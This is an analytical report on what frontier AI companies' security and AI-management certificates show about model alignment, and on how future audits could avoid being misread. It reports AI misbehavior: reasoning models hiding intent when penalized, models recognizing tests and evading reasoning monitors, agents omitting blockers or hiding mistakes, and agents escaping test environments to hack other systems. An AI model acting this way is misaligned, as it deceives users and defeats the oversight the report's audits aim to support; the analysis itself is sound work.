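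Professionals probably make fewer of the mistakes that the padlock survey found. But expertise in one field doesn't always carry over to another. A security specialist may know exactly what an ISO 27001 auditor checks without knowing what could go wrong in a payroll formula. An expert's understanding can also be lost as it passes through an organization. When the Post Office answered the BBC, it left out Ismay's caveat about Ernst & Young's audit.

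## What do frontier AI companies' certificates cover, and what do they show about alignment?

Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, sell to many of the same professional buyers who collect SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates from payroll providers. These buyers want to know who can read the data they send. They may also want to know how the model will behave, such as whether a coding assistant that can't fix a failing test will report the failure or delete the test without telling the user. The question about model behavior concerns alignment, which is whether an AI system's goals and behavior match what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is watching it.

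### What five companies hold

Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google makes Gemini, Meta makes Llama and xAI makes Grok. Their public pages name these attestations for their AI products:

| Company | SOC 2 | ISO 27001 | ISO 42001 | FedRAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Types I and II, commercial products | Yes, commercial products | Since January 2025 | High, for Claude for Government |
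| OpenAI | Type II, July 2025 to June 2026 | Yes, for the API, Codex and several versions of ChatGPT | Yes, consumer and business products and models | Moderate, for separate government versions |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Since December 2024 | High, since March 2025 |
| Meta | None named | None named | None named | None named |
| xAI | Type II | None named | Cited only as a reference | Seeking High |

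The US government's FedRAMP program has three main levels (Low, Moderate and High), depending on how much harm a breach would do.

OpenAI publishes the most detail. Its *Product compliance status* (2026), dated July 28, shows which of eight business products have SOC 2, ISO 27001 and the privacy standard ISO 27701. Six have all three, while ChatGPT Business and an agent platform called Presence have two. The table has no column for ISO 42001. That standard appears on OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page, where the company describes an AI management system covering its "consumer and business AI products and models". The other scope statements on that page don't mention models. They cover services, the systems that support them, and the parts of ChatGPT that handle payments.

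The same page lists everything under "Our accreditations", a term often misused for certifications. It also states that the registry of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, has evaluated OpenAI's products, but the badge next to this statement reads "Self-Assessment".

According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the latest SOC 2 report covers July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026. OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 Astra model in November 2026, more than four months after that period ended.

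Anthropic lists SOC 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 for commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API, and refers users of its consumer plans to a different page. Some of its attestations overlap, so a buyer who counts them separately counts some of the same evidence twice. For example, TX-RAMP's *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026), a Texas state security certificate for Claude, describes the service as running in an environment that Anthropic's SOC 2 auditor had assessed.

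Google's list is the longest. Google Cloud's table of attestations for Gemini for Google Cloud has 14 rows, all marked "Yes". Only ISO 42001 is specifically about AI. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* lists its scope as Google Cloud Platform, Google Workspace and the Gemini app. That summary doesn't mention Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops the models.

Meta holds attestations for products other than its AI models. WhatsApp Business advertises a SOC 2 report on an interface that companies use to send messages, and Meta has an ISO 27001 certificate for managing virtual reality headsets. For its AI models, Meta's *Llama API Data Commitments* describes an information security management system but names no certificate. A buyer who heard that "Meta has SOC 2" and assumed the report covered Llama would be making the wrong-object error.

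xAI's *Security* page states that the company is SOC 2 Type 2 compliant and that customers must sign a confidentiality agreement to see the details of its attestations. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) cites ISO 42001 among the standards it "references", which does not mean that xAI is certified to that standard. The entry for Grok in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* (2026) is a questionnaire with yes-or-no answers.

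FedRAMP authorizations apply to particular versions of a product. According to Anthropic's *Claude for government* page, Claude for Government is authorized at the High level, while Claude Enterprise is for government uses that don't need authorization. Anthropic warns that a federal buyer who orders Claude Enterprise through Amazon's marketplace gets a product without FedRAMP authorization. The two products still have much in common. *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026) says the coding tool Anthropic began offering to agencies in July 2026 is "built on the same application our commercial customers use" but delivered through an authorized environment. If both versions run the same model, its dispositions are the same in both, and only the security around it differs.

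### What an ISO 42001 auditor examines

ISO 42001 is the only standard in the table written for AI, so it is the most likely to bear on how a model behaves. In *ISO 42001*, Sigman (2025) describes the process plainly from an auditor's perspective, though he has an interest in the standard's success because he works for Schellman, the company that certified Anthropic.

In the first stage, which takes a day or two, the auditor reads the company's policies and other documents to see whether its AI management system is well designed and ready for a full audit. In the second, which takes one to three weeks, the auditor interviews staff, observes how they work and collects evidence that they follow the procedures. The company gets its certificate after it has dealt with any failures to meet the standard. The standard has 38 controls, grouped under nine objectives, which cover topics such as risk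 and impact assessments, data management, and the stages of an AI system's life from design to retirement.

The certificate lasts three years. In the second and third years, the auditor does a shorter audit that focuses on how the system operates, how the company measures its performance, how it improves, and a sample of the controls. A full audit follows in the fourth year.

A company that never tests its models should have trouble passing, because the standard calls for it to define and document how it verifies its AI systems. But the company chooses the tests and the results it will accept. Google Cloud says the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

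Suppose two companies each run 1,000 test conversations to see whether their models lie to customers. Both have a written procedure, a named manager and a committee that reviews the results. The first company's model lies in 2 conversations and the second's in 60. The second committee records the figure, decides the risk is acceptable because a person checks every reply, and schedules more training. An auditor could properly find that both companies conform to the standard. Their certificates would look alike, so a customer couldn't tell from them which model lies 30 times as often.

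The certificate also remains in place as models change. Schellman issued Anthropic's in January 2025, and Anthropic still listed it in July 2026, after releasing several newer models. This makes sense for a management system, which is supposed to work for whatever the company builds next, but it means the same certificate now covers a system used for models that didn't exist when the auditor first visited.

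The companies are less careful about this distinction in their announcements. Manfra (2024) wrote in *Google Cloud's commitment to responsible AI is now ISO/IEC certified* that the certificate assures customers that "our AI services meet the industry standards for quality, safety, and ethical considerations". But an auditor who certifies a management system hasn't judged the services. Bureau Veritas warns holders of other management certificates against this kind of claim.

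Anthropic (2025) was more careful in announcing its own certificate, which it said provided independent validation of a framework for identifying and reducing risks. The announcement lists "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" as an element of that framework. This means that Anthropic has a process for verifying how Claude behaves, though a quick reader could think that Schellman had verified the behavior itself. Anthropic also hoped the certificate would offer assurance of its "strong commitment to AI safety". It can be evidence of that commitment, but a committed company may still build a model that does something the company didn't intend.

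### What SOC 2 and FedRAMP require about AI

According to Sigman, SOC 2 has no specific requirements for governing AI, but some of its criteria touch on relevant subjects, so a company can add AI controls to the examination. A buyer therefore has to read the full report to find out whether the auditor looked at anything specific to AI.

OpenAI's report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy. It leaves out processing integrity, the optional part that would have helped the payroll customer and that comes closest to covering how a system performs. But including it might not help much with a chatbot. An auditor can compare a wage calculation with the right answer, but most requests to a language model have no single right answer. The auditor would probably just check that each request reached the intended model and that the reply came back complete.

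FedRAMP is explicitly about information security. The White House memorandum that sets its current policy, *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program*, says its primary purpose is to help agencies choose cloud services with suitable safeguards for the information they process. In August 2025 the program began prioritizing chatbots for federal workers. According to FedRAMP (2025), to qualify, a service had to offer features such as single sign-on, keep customers' data separate and be able to meet FedRAMP's security requirements within two months. It also had to be available on a federal purchasing contract and show either demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the government's chief information officers. None of the criteria covered whether the chatbot's answers were accurate, honest or unbiased. That is reasonable for a security program,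 as long as agencies check those things elsewhere.

### A coverage table for AI

The table below compares AI companies' attestations with risks, as Deloitte's table did for Horizon. "Safeguards" means an assessor examines the company's measures against the risk, and "procedures" means an assessor examines how the company manages the risk without judging the result. The ratings describe what the criteria normally require, though a company can volunteer for more.

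| Attestation | Theft of models | User privacy | Misuse by customers | Unintended model behavior | Unfair treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Safeguards, if stored models are in scope | Safeguards, if the company includes privacy | None | None | None |
| ISO 27001 | Safeguards, if stored models are in scope | Partial: keeping data secret | None | None | None |
| ISO 42001 | Procedures | Procedures | Procedures | Procedures | Procedures |
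| FedRAMP | Safeguards, if stored models are in scope | Safeguards for government data | None | None | None |

The first column is weaker than a buyer might expect. A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. A security attestation ought to cover the protection of that file, but it may not cover every place the file is stored. The scope statements that OpenAI publishes for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 concern the services it sells to customers, and the company may also store weights on the computers where it trains models. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers*, auditors should confirm that training environments and data pipelines fall within the scope of a company's SOC 2 or ISO audits, which suggests that some audits leave them out.

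Misuse is different from unauthorized access. A criminal who logs in to his own paid account and asks for help writing a virus hasn't bypassed any access control. The company may have filters that block such requests, but the security criteria don't require an assessor to test them.

For unfair treatment, ISO 42001 covers how a company manages the risk of bias but, as in Workday's case, not the selection rates.

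ISO 42001 covers every column of the table because it applies the same procedural test to each risk. A buyer who skims the table might therefore rank it first, but a SOC 2 report that included the model weights would be far more informative about theft.

### What security contributes to alignment

An attacker who can write to a model's training data could teach it a hidden behavior, such as approving any invoice that contains a certain phrase. Access controls make such tampering harder, and records of changes make it easier to discover. Access controls also help keep people from stealing a model and running it without the developer's filters and monitoring.

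A test of whether a model deceives people is of little use if somebody can edit the scores or leak the questions to the team that trains the model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, therefore has reason to get a security audit. In METR's *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025), the auditor examined METR's description of its evaluation platform and the design of its controls as of August 1, 2025. The report gives AI companies some reason to trust METR with their data, but the auditor did not examine whether METR asks the models the right questions.

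Security can also limit the damage a misaligned model does. A model with access to only one folder can't delete anything outside it, and a log the model can't alter will show what it did. These protections don't depend on knowing the model's goals, so they are especially useful while nobody can measure those goals reliably.

Some people would treat security and safety as one subject, because an AI agent, a model that takes actions on a computer by itself, can be what a company needs protection from, much like a dishonest employee with a valid password. The companies already combine the two in their planning. Anthropic says its frameworks call for stronger security when a model reaches certain capability thresholds, and that one of them covers both the protection of weights and the risk that a model sabotages work or escapes control. In a report to the OECD, OpenAI said it classifies AI risks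 in a single framework, which draws on general principles aligned with ISO 27001 and on separate considerations specific to AI.

This is a good argument for having the same people plan both kinds of protection, but a good result on one doesn't necessarily mean a good result on the other. OpenAI's framework needed the considerations specific to AI because the ISO principles didn't include them. xAI treats a tendency to deceive users as a separate risk from vulnerability to "jailbreaks", in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its rules.

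In the test for the wrong-property error, we assume that the SOC 2 auditor was honest, made no mistakes and examined every computer the company owns. The model could still have learned in training to report work as finished when it wasn't. Access controls would not reveal that behavior, because no intruder put it there and the model is running exactly as stored.

OpenAI's trust portal has a page where customers can request the company's SOC 2 report. The same page links to OpenAI's research on misbehavior in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. OpenAI writes there that these models exploit loopholes when they get the chance, and that penalizing their "bad thoughts" doesn't stop most of the misbehavior but makes the models hide their intent. The report and the research don't contradict each other, because the auditor and the researchers examined different things.

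### A proof that has the same gap

Even a mathematical proof can leave this gap, so a stricter auditor may not close it. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) examine certified robustness, a technique that gives a guarantee about a single prediction by an AI model.

The technique addresses a weakness in image classifiers. An attacker can alter a picture of a stop sign so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the classifier will label it a speed limit sign. A robustness certificate guarantees that no change smaller than a certain size will alter the label.

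In one common method, called randomized smoothing, a computer makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each and counts how the system labels them. The guaranteed size, or radius, is then

radius = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*) − Φ⁻¹(*q*))

where σ is the amount of noise, *p* is a cautious low estimate of how often the most common label appears, *q* is a cautious high estimate for the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a distance on the bell curve. If σ is 0.5, *p* is 90% and *q* is 10%, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.64.

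The formula does not include the correct label. If the system calls 90% of the noisy copies of a stop sign picture a speed limit sign, the certificate still has a radius of 0.64. An attacker may also have already altered the picture, in which case the certificate guarantees that small further changes won't change the attacker's label. Cullen and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that assigns the same label to every input with a fixed expectation of 0.75. It would earn a certificate for every input despite being nearly useless.

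They conclude that users who misunderstand the guarantee may get "more security theater than actual security." They also argue that only the absence of a certificate is reliable information to act on, because it shows that the prediction is not known to be stable.

The parallel with company certificates is limited, because a robustness certificate concerns one input to one model and its proof is much stronger evidence than an auditor's interviews. But that strength makes the comparison useful. A system proven to resist outside interference can still behave incorrectly, and a careless assessor can't explain that gap.

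### Evidence that does concern alignment

Researchers test alignment most directly by putting a model in a situation where it could misbehave and recording what it does. They might give an agent a task it can't finish because a file is missing, then see whether it reports the problem or falsely reports success.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports such results. The new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions.

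A customer deciding whether to let the model work unsupervised can use these results. The company's certificates can't help the customer choose between the old model and the new one, because the same management system and security controls apply to both. In Bayesian terms, the certificates have a likelihood ratio of 1 for comparing two models from one company. A ratio for comparing companies is also hard to estimate, because there are only a handful of companies and most hold similar attestations.

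Behavioral tests have their own serious weakness, which is that a model may recognize them. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report published with the model, reports more signs that the model recognized when it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, quotes these findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026).

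If a model behaves well whenever it recognizes a test, then

misbehavior seen in tests = misbehavior when unobserved × share of tests not recognized

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of tasks when it thinks nobody is watching, and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half the tests, researchers will see a rate of 2.5%. If its successor has the same tendency but recognizes 80% of the tests, they will see 1%. Alignment would appear to have improved, although the only change was that the successor recognized more tests.

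A perfect test result also tells researchers less if the model recognized some of the tests. If a model never misbehaves in 300 independent tests, researchers can normally be 95% confident that its true rate of misbehavior is below about 1%. If it recognized 240 of those tests, only the other 60 count, and the limit rises to about 5%. Researchers rarely know how many tests a model recognized, so they usually can't correct the figure.

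Studying a model's internals could help with this problem. Researchers can record the activity inside a model while it gives answers they know to be honest or dishonest, train a simple program to tell the two patterns apart, and then look for the dishonest pattern in new situations. They can also look for a pattern that appears when the model recognizes that it is being tested. This evidence doesn't depend entirely on the model's outward behavior, but a pattern that marks dishonesty in a laboratory exercise may not mark it in real work, and researchers can find only the patterns they have learned to look for.

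Alignment tests still test for alignment even when a model can recognize them as tests. They can miss faults, but better tests should miss fewer. Improving a SOC 2 audit would not make it detect deception by a model unless someone added a criterion for it.

### When agents left their test environments

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026) says that the European Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both as soon as December. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act doesn't cover such testing because it exempts research.

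Both companies had attestations in force in the middle of the year. OpenAI's SOC 2 report covers a period ending on June 30, and its compliance table listed ISO 27001 on July 28. Anthropic listed its ISO 42001 certificate on July 23, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) had included it since the previous October. OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report would not cover an incident after June, but the company's ISO certification doesn't depend on the report's period.

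This alone doesn't show that the auditors failed. The published scope statements for the security audits concern services for customers, so they may not cover a test environment for a new model. If the environment was in scope and its barriers were weak, the auditors may have missed the kind of fault they were supposed to find. The summaries on the companies' websites don't show which is the case. A company can have an incident and still conform to ISO 42001, provided that it has procedures for responding and follows them.

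The escapes are the best example of how security and alignment overlap. A secure test environment would have kept the agents out of other people's systems, but it would not have changed what they tried to do. An agent that tries to break out and fails still gives its developer reason to worry, even though a security auditor would not need to record the attempt.

### Has anyone made the mistake?

No buyer or regulator is known to have taken a security certificate as proof that an AI model was aligned. The Commission reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI about containment and testing, as a regulator should if it doesn't accept certificates as an answer.

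The closest examples come from sellers. Google Workspace (2025) announced a German government security attestation for Gemini. It said the attestation built on a "comprehensive set of safety, privacy, and security standards", including SOC 1, 2 and 3, two ISO standards for cloud security and privacy, and ISO 42001. Only ISO 42001 has much to do with AI safety. SOC 1, for example, concerns customers' financial reporting. A reader could conclude that six or seven assessors had checked whether Gemini was safe.

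Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments lists nine ways in which it assesses risk. Certification comes last, after much more relevant work, including tests for deception and evaluations by METR and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The certificate is for Anthropic's AI management system, but Anthropic describes certification as "independent validation of our risk frameworks". The same page uses "framework" for its policies on catastrophic risk, so a reader might think that Schellman had endorsed those policies. Still, the list as a whole makes it fairly clear that certification doesn't replace testing the models.

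Grok is the case where a security credential might most easily have distracted people from a model's behavior. With US Department of Agriculture backing, xAI began seeking FedRAMP High authorization in spring 2026. FedScoop's *Grok-maker xAI gets USDA backing in pursuit of FedRAMP High authorization* reports that the process involves more than 400 security controls and could take a couple of years. The article slightly overstates what authorization shows when it says that it typically means a tool is "ripe for the federal government's most sensitive workloads".

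Grok's critics did not treat government authorization as evidence that its answers were unbiased. A coalition of more than 30 groups had urged the government to bar it because of false, racist and sexually exploitative output, and officials at several agencies had raised concerns about its safety and reliability. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that granting the authorization would undermine public trust in how the government adopts AI. She worried that Grok would be authorized despite its biased answers. Techzine's *Is Grok enterprise ready?* also contrasted the product's SOC 2 compliance with its controversies.

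Grok's failures were notorious, though, so they were hard to overlook. A buyer is more likely to treat a security certificate as evidence of alignment when a model has no public scandals and the purchasing form has only a box for SOC 2. Some advice to buyers is meant to prevent this. *Asking Your Providers About AI*, a guide from GovRAMP, which checks cloud security for state and local governments, suggests asking what the AI can do, whether a person must confirm consequential actions, and how much notice customers will get before the model changes.

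The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that buyers understand the difference, because purchasing files are usually private. The Post Office's papers, for example, were private until the trial and the inquiry.

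## How could frontier AI audits be designed so that they are not misread?

Six AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). From 2028, an Illinois law will require annual audits of large frontier developers. Companies that get good results will want to advertise them, and buyers who now collect SOC 2 reports will file the new findings with them. The designers of these audits can still decide what readers learn from the first page.

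### Reporting each risk separately

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposal so far. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. Several of his coauthors work for organizations that assess AI, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would benefit if auditing grew. The paper nonetheless openly discusses what audits miss.

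Under the proposal, auditors would use confidential information to check AI companies' claims about four kinds of risk:

- Intentional misuse is when people use a model to do harm, for example to carry out a cyberattack or a fraud.
- Unintended system behavior is when a model does something its developers and users didn't want, such as permanently deleting important files.
- Information security concerns the theft of model weights or customers' data, and sabotage of the models.
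- Emergent social phenomena are harms that grow out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

Unintended behavior includes both misalignment and incompetence. An agent may delete a file because it confused two folders, or because the file showed that its work had failed. An auditor who reports "two harmful deletions in 1,000 tasks" has tested for unintended behavior but hasn't established whether the model was misaligned. Readers who care about alignment need the two kinds of deletion counted separately.

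Brundage and colleagues also warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone judges a whole company by one part of it. Most of these are wrong-object errors. An auditor might examine the public chatbot but not a riskier model that only employees use. The company might loosen a filter after the audit, or combine several harmless models into a harmful system. It might also protect its public service well but leave the computers that store its model weights exposed. Brundage and colleagues recommend auditing the company as a whole and having auditors state what they assumed when they treated a part as typical.

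That remedy doesn't prevent the wrong-property error, because an audit of the whole company may still cover only its security.

The proposal also includes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much confidence an audit supports. It stresses that its cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Estimated cost | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
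| AAL-2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they didn't sample; undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At AAL-1, auditors largely rely on the company's own account of how it works. At AAL-2, they also repeat some of the company's tests, interview staff in several departments and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. At AAL-3, they can access every model and have the authority to investigate anything. AAL-4 borrows its standard from arms control, where each side assumes the other may cheat. In January 2026, the paper considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable and counted METR's review of an Anthropic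 report on sabotage risk among the first examples.

A high assurance level can still mislead customers if the audit covers a different risk from the one they care about. Suppose one company has an AAL-3 audit of its information security only, while a rival has an AAL-1 audit of unintended behavior. A customer wants to know whether each company's coding agent will admit when it has failed, and initially puts the chance at 50% for both. If 90% of companies with honest agents pass the security audit, and so do 90% of companies with dishonest ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a pass tells the customer nothing about honesty. If the short behavioral audit passes 90% of honest agents and 60% of dishonest ones, the ratio is 1.5 and a pass raises the customer's estimate to 60%, so the AAL-1 audit is more useful to this customer despite its lower level.

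The scale makes this mistake easy because both the depth and the breadth of the audit increase with the level. At AAL-3, everything the company does is in scope unless someone excludes it. A reader who knows this could assume that any AAL-3 audit covered all four risks, but the proposal lets individual audits concentrate on particular ones. Auditors could avoid the problem by assigning a level to each risk rather than to the company as a whole, for example "information security, AAL-3; unintended behavior, not audited". Brundage and colleagues already want each report to list its exclusions and the reason for each, such as a lack of resources or the company's refusal to give access. Those exclusions also need to appear wherever the level is cited.

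### Conclusions that lapse

Brundage and colleagues propose that a certification should last only as long as the conditions it was based on. The auditor would name those conditions, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If one of them changed materially, the certification would automatically drop to a lower status until the auditor had reviewed the change. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as governance, once or twice a year. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously monitor the model's behavior.

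This would deal with a weakness of Anthropic's ISO 42001 certificate, which stayed in force while the company released several new models. It would also answer one of Ismay's arguments against an independent review of Horizon, which was that Fujitsu's next upgrade would make the findings out of date. Under such a system, an upgrade would prompt another review.

As the paper acknowledges, there is no agreed definition of a material change. If every adjustment to a filter suspends the certificate, customers will learn to ignore suspensions. If only a new model suspends it, a company could give an existing agent access to customers' email without any review.

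### Limits written into law

The European Union's AI Act contains a rule against the wrong-property error. The rule relies on a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities treat a product as meeting a legal requirement unless someone shows that it doesn't.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 42(2), a system with a certificate from an official EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements, but only "in so far as" the certificate covers them. The developer still has to show that the system is accurate and robust, even though those requirements are in the same article. If the certificate covers data theft but not attempts to corrupt the training data, the developer also has to address those attempts separately.

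The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital parts, has a matching rule. Under Article 12, a high-risk AI system that meets that act's security requirements can also count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, but the article expressly leaves the accuracy and robustness requirements unaffected. Article 27 limits the effect of cybersecurity certificates with the same "in so far as" wording. Most of the Cyber Resilience Act's obligations apply from December 11, 2027.

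The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act would delay the high-risk requirements but leave Article 42 unchanged. In January 2026 the Commission also proposed replacing the Cybersecurity Act, which sets up the certification schemes behind Article 42's presumption. Those schemes may therefore change even if the presumption doesn't.

English building guidance accepted Class 0, a rating for a panel's surface, as sufficient for the outside of a tower. Under a rule like Article 42(2) of the AI Act, the rating would have counted only toward requirements about surfaces. Such a rule governs how authorities treat a certificate, but buyers who have never heard of the rule can still misread the certificate. Article 42(2) itself applies to high-risk systems, and the Act deals with general-purpose models in a separate chapter.

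American proposals to give certified developers legal protection need a similar limit. An early version of California's SB 813, a bill introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models. Developers could then have used the certificate as a defense when sued over injuries or property damage. Suppose a certifier tested only whether a model helps people make weapons, and the model then wiped a hospital's records. The certificate should be no defense, because the certifier never tested for that fault. If the law allowed the defense anyway, courts would have to repeat the mistake of treating a certificate for one risk as coverage of another. Developers would also have a strong reason to look for the easiest certifier.

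Brundage and colleagues recommend a narrower legal protection, for researchers and auditors who examine AI systems in good faith. It would apply only if they followed good auditing practice, and it wouldn't excuse the developer.

### Who may use the badge, and for what

ISO/IEC 17021-1, a standard for organizations that certify management systems, already has rules against misleading certification marks. Under its 2015 edition, the mark and any text beside it must leave no doubt about what the certifier has certified. A client can't put the mark on a product or its packaging, or use it in any other way that people could take to mean the product conforms.

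The client may still print a sentence saying that it has a certified management system. The sentence has to name the client, the certifier, the kind of system and the standard, and it can't imply that a product or service is certified. If a client breaks the rules, the certifier has to act, whether by demanding a correction, suspending or withdrawing the certificate, publicizing the violation or going to court. Certifiers therefore have several milder options before the "noisy withdrawal" that Munter recommended to accountants.

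Google announced that its ISO 42001 certificate assured customers that its AI services met industry standards for quality and safety. The rule appears to forbid this kind of statement, but Google pays the certifier that would have to object. How well such a rule works depends on whether certifiers are willing to challenge their clients, or accreditation bodies are willing to check.

The standard also doesn't bind the accountants who write SOC 2 reports or the researchers at METR who test models. They could get much the same result with a contract that sets how the company may describe their work, as Munter suggested. The contract should include a sentence that names the specific property the auditor checked, following the FTC's rule for environmental seals. That sentence should also be short enough to copy, because a contract can't control what a journalist or a purchasing department writes.

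### One badge for several tests

Another approach is to put more testing behind the badge, since many buyers will look only for that. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also works on insurance for agents. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. In October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, the accountants' institute that created SAS 70 and SOC 2, announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says it includes technical testing of agents, with retests every quarter. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which certified Anthropic and sells assurance of this kind.

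This is an improvement for buyers who only want to tick a box. They used to get a security report, but now they would get some evidence of how the agent behaves, and they wouldn't have to read a caveat. Quarterly retesting also makes the evidence less likely to describe an old version.

A single badge can hide large differences. Suppose a certifier scores six subjects out of 100 and requires an average of 80. One company scores 80 in everything. Another scores 96 in five subjects and 0 in safety, which also averages 80, and gets the same badge. If the certifier also required at least 70 in each subject, the second company would fail, and a buyer could conclude that any company with the badge had scored at least 70 in all six. AIUC-1 avoids this problem because it sets requirements under each subject instead of averaging scores. But the badge alone doesn't show how hard the tests were in each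 subject.

AICPA and AIUC market their AI assurance certification in a way that makes people more likely to read too much into it. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. "Comprehensive" suggests that nothing is missing, but "business risk" is narrower than the risks that worry people about frontier AI. Companies also often build their agents on another company's model, and certifying the agent doesn't certify that model.

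BlackLine, which sells corporate accounting software, said in November that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn AIUC-1, as Bramwell reports in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). The certificate has some bearing on whether BlackLine's agents keep accurate books, because AIUC-1's reliability section covers made-up answers and mistakes in using other software. But an agent that never invents a figure can still post a genuine one to the wrong account, so a finance director who takes the certificate as proof of accurate books may be mistaken. To answer the subpostmasters' question of whether the sums are right, the agents have to be tested on bookkeeping tasks, and the finance director should ask to see the results.

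### What the Illinois audits will show

Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, is the first American state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers. The requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

Law firms already describe the audit in different ways. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of the company's compliance with the act and an assessment of its internal controls for compliance. DLA Piper (2026) and Wilson Sonsini describe a narrower audit, of compliance with the requirements on frontier AI frameworks, which are companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* says the auditor assesses whether the developer has "substantially complied".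 But Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the auditors will be "examining model risks and mitigations".

A client who read only the last description would expect the auditors to test models. The others describe a check on whether the company did what the law and its own framework require. If a company's framework commits it to testing each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and the company runs every test, an auditor could properly find that it complied. If the framework contains no commitment about false reports to users, the model could mislead users every day without affecting that finding. Providers had similar freedom under SAS 70, when they wrote the objectives that their auditors checked. Illinois gives companies less freedom, because its law prescribes subjects that the framework must cover. But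 MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the Illinois, California and New York laws all concentrate on the most severe harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction.

The law does have good protections against weak auditing. The auditor needs technical expertise in frontier AI safety and, according to Wilson Sonsini, gets unredacted versions of published materials. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the bill became law, says that the auditor can't have any financial interest in the company beyond the fee, and that the fee can't depend on the results. The auditor's report must describe any failure to comply. A summary and a redacted report become public within 30 days, according to the technology vendor Carahsoft.

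These protections should make the finding reliable, which will make people more tempted to apply it to risks the audit didn't cover. "Passes Illinois safety audit" would be a natural headline in 2028. A better summary would begin, "The company followed its own published plan for preventing catastrophes," and then list the risks the plan leaves out.

### What the White House accord promises

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House accord of September 29, 2026, which mentions alignment. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of checks. Companies should have controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep models from hacking other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, an outside auditor or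 evaluator should assess them independently, and a board committee should oversee it all.

The outside auditor therefore judges the controls, not the model. Suppose a company's monitoring software is supposed to flag every conversation in which an agent hides a mistake. The auditor plants 200 such conversations, the software flags 190, and the auditor reports that the control works. The agent may still hide mistakes in one conversation out of 50, so a reader who took the report as a finding of alignment would have confused the software's ability to detect hidden mistakes with evidence that the agent doesn't hide them.

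Under the accord's timetable, auditors may also spend their first month without the stated requirements that an attestation needs. The companies are to hire them by December 31 but have until January 31, 2027 to put minimum internal standards for the controls in place. The companies will also write those standards themselves. The commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that they include no date for finishing the audits.

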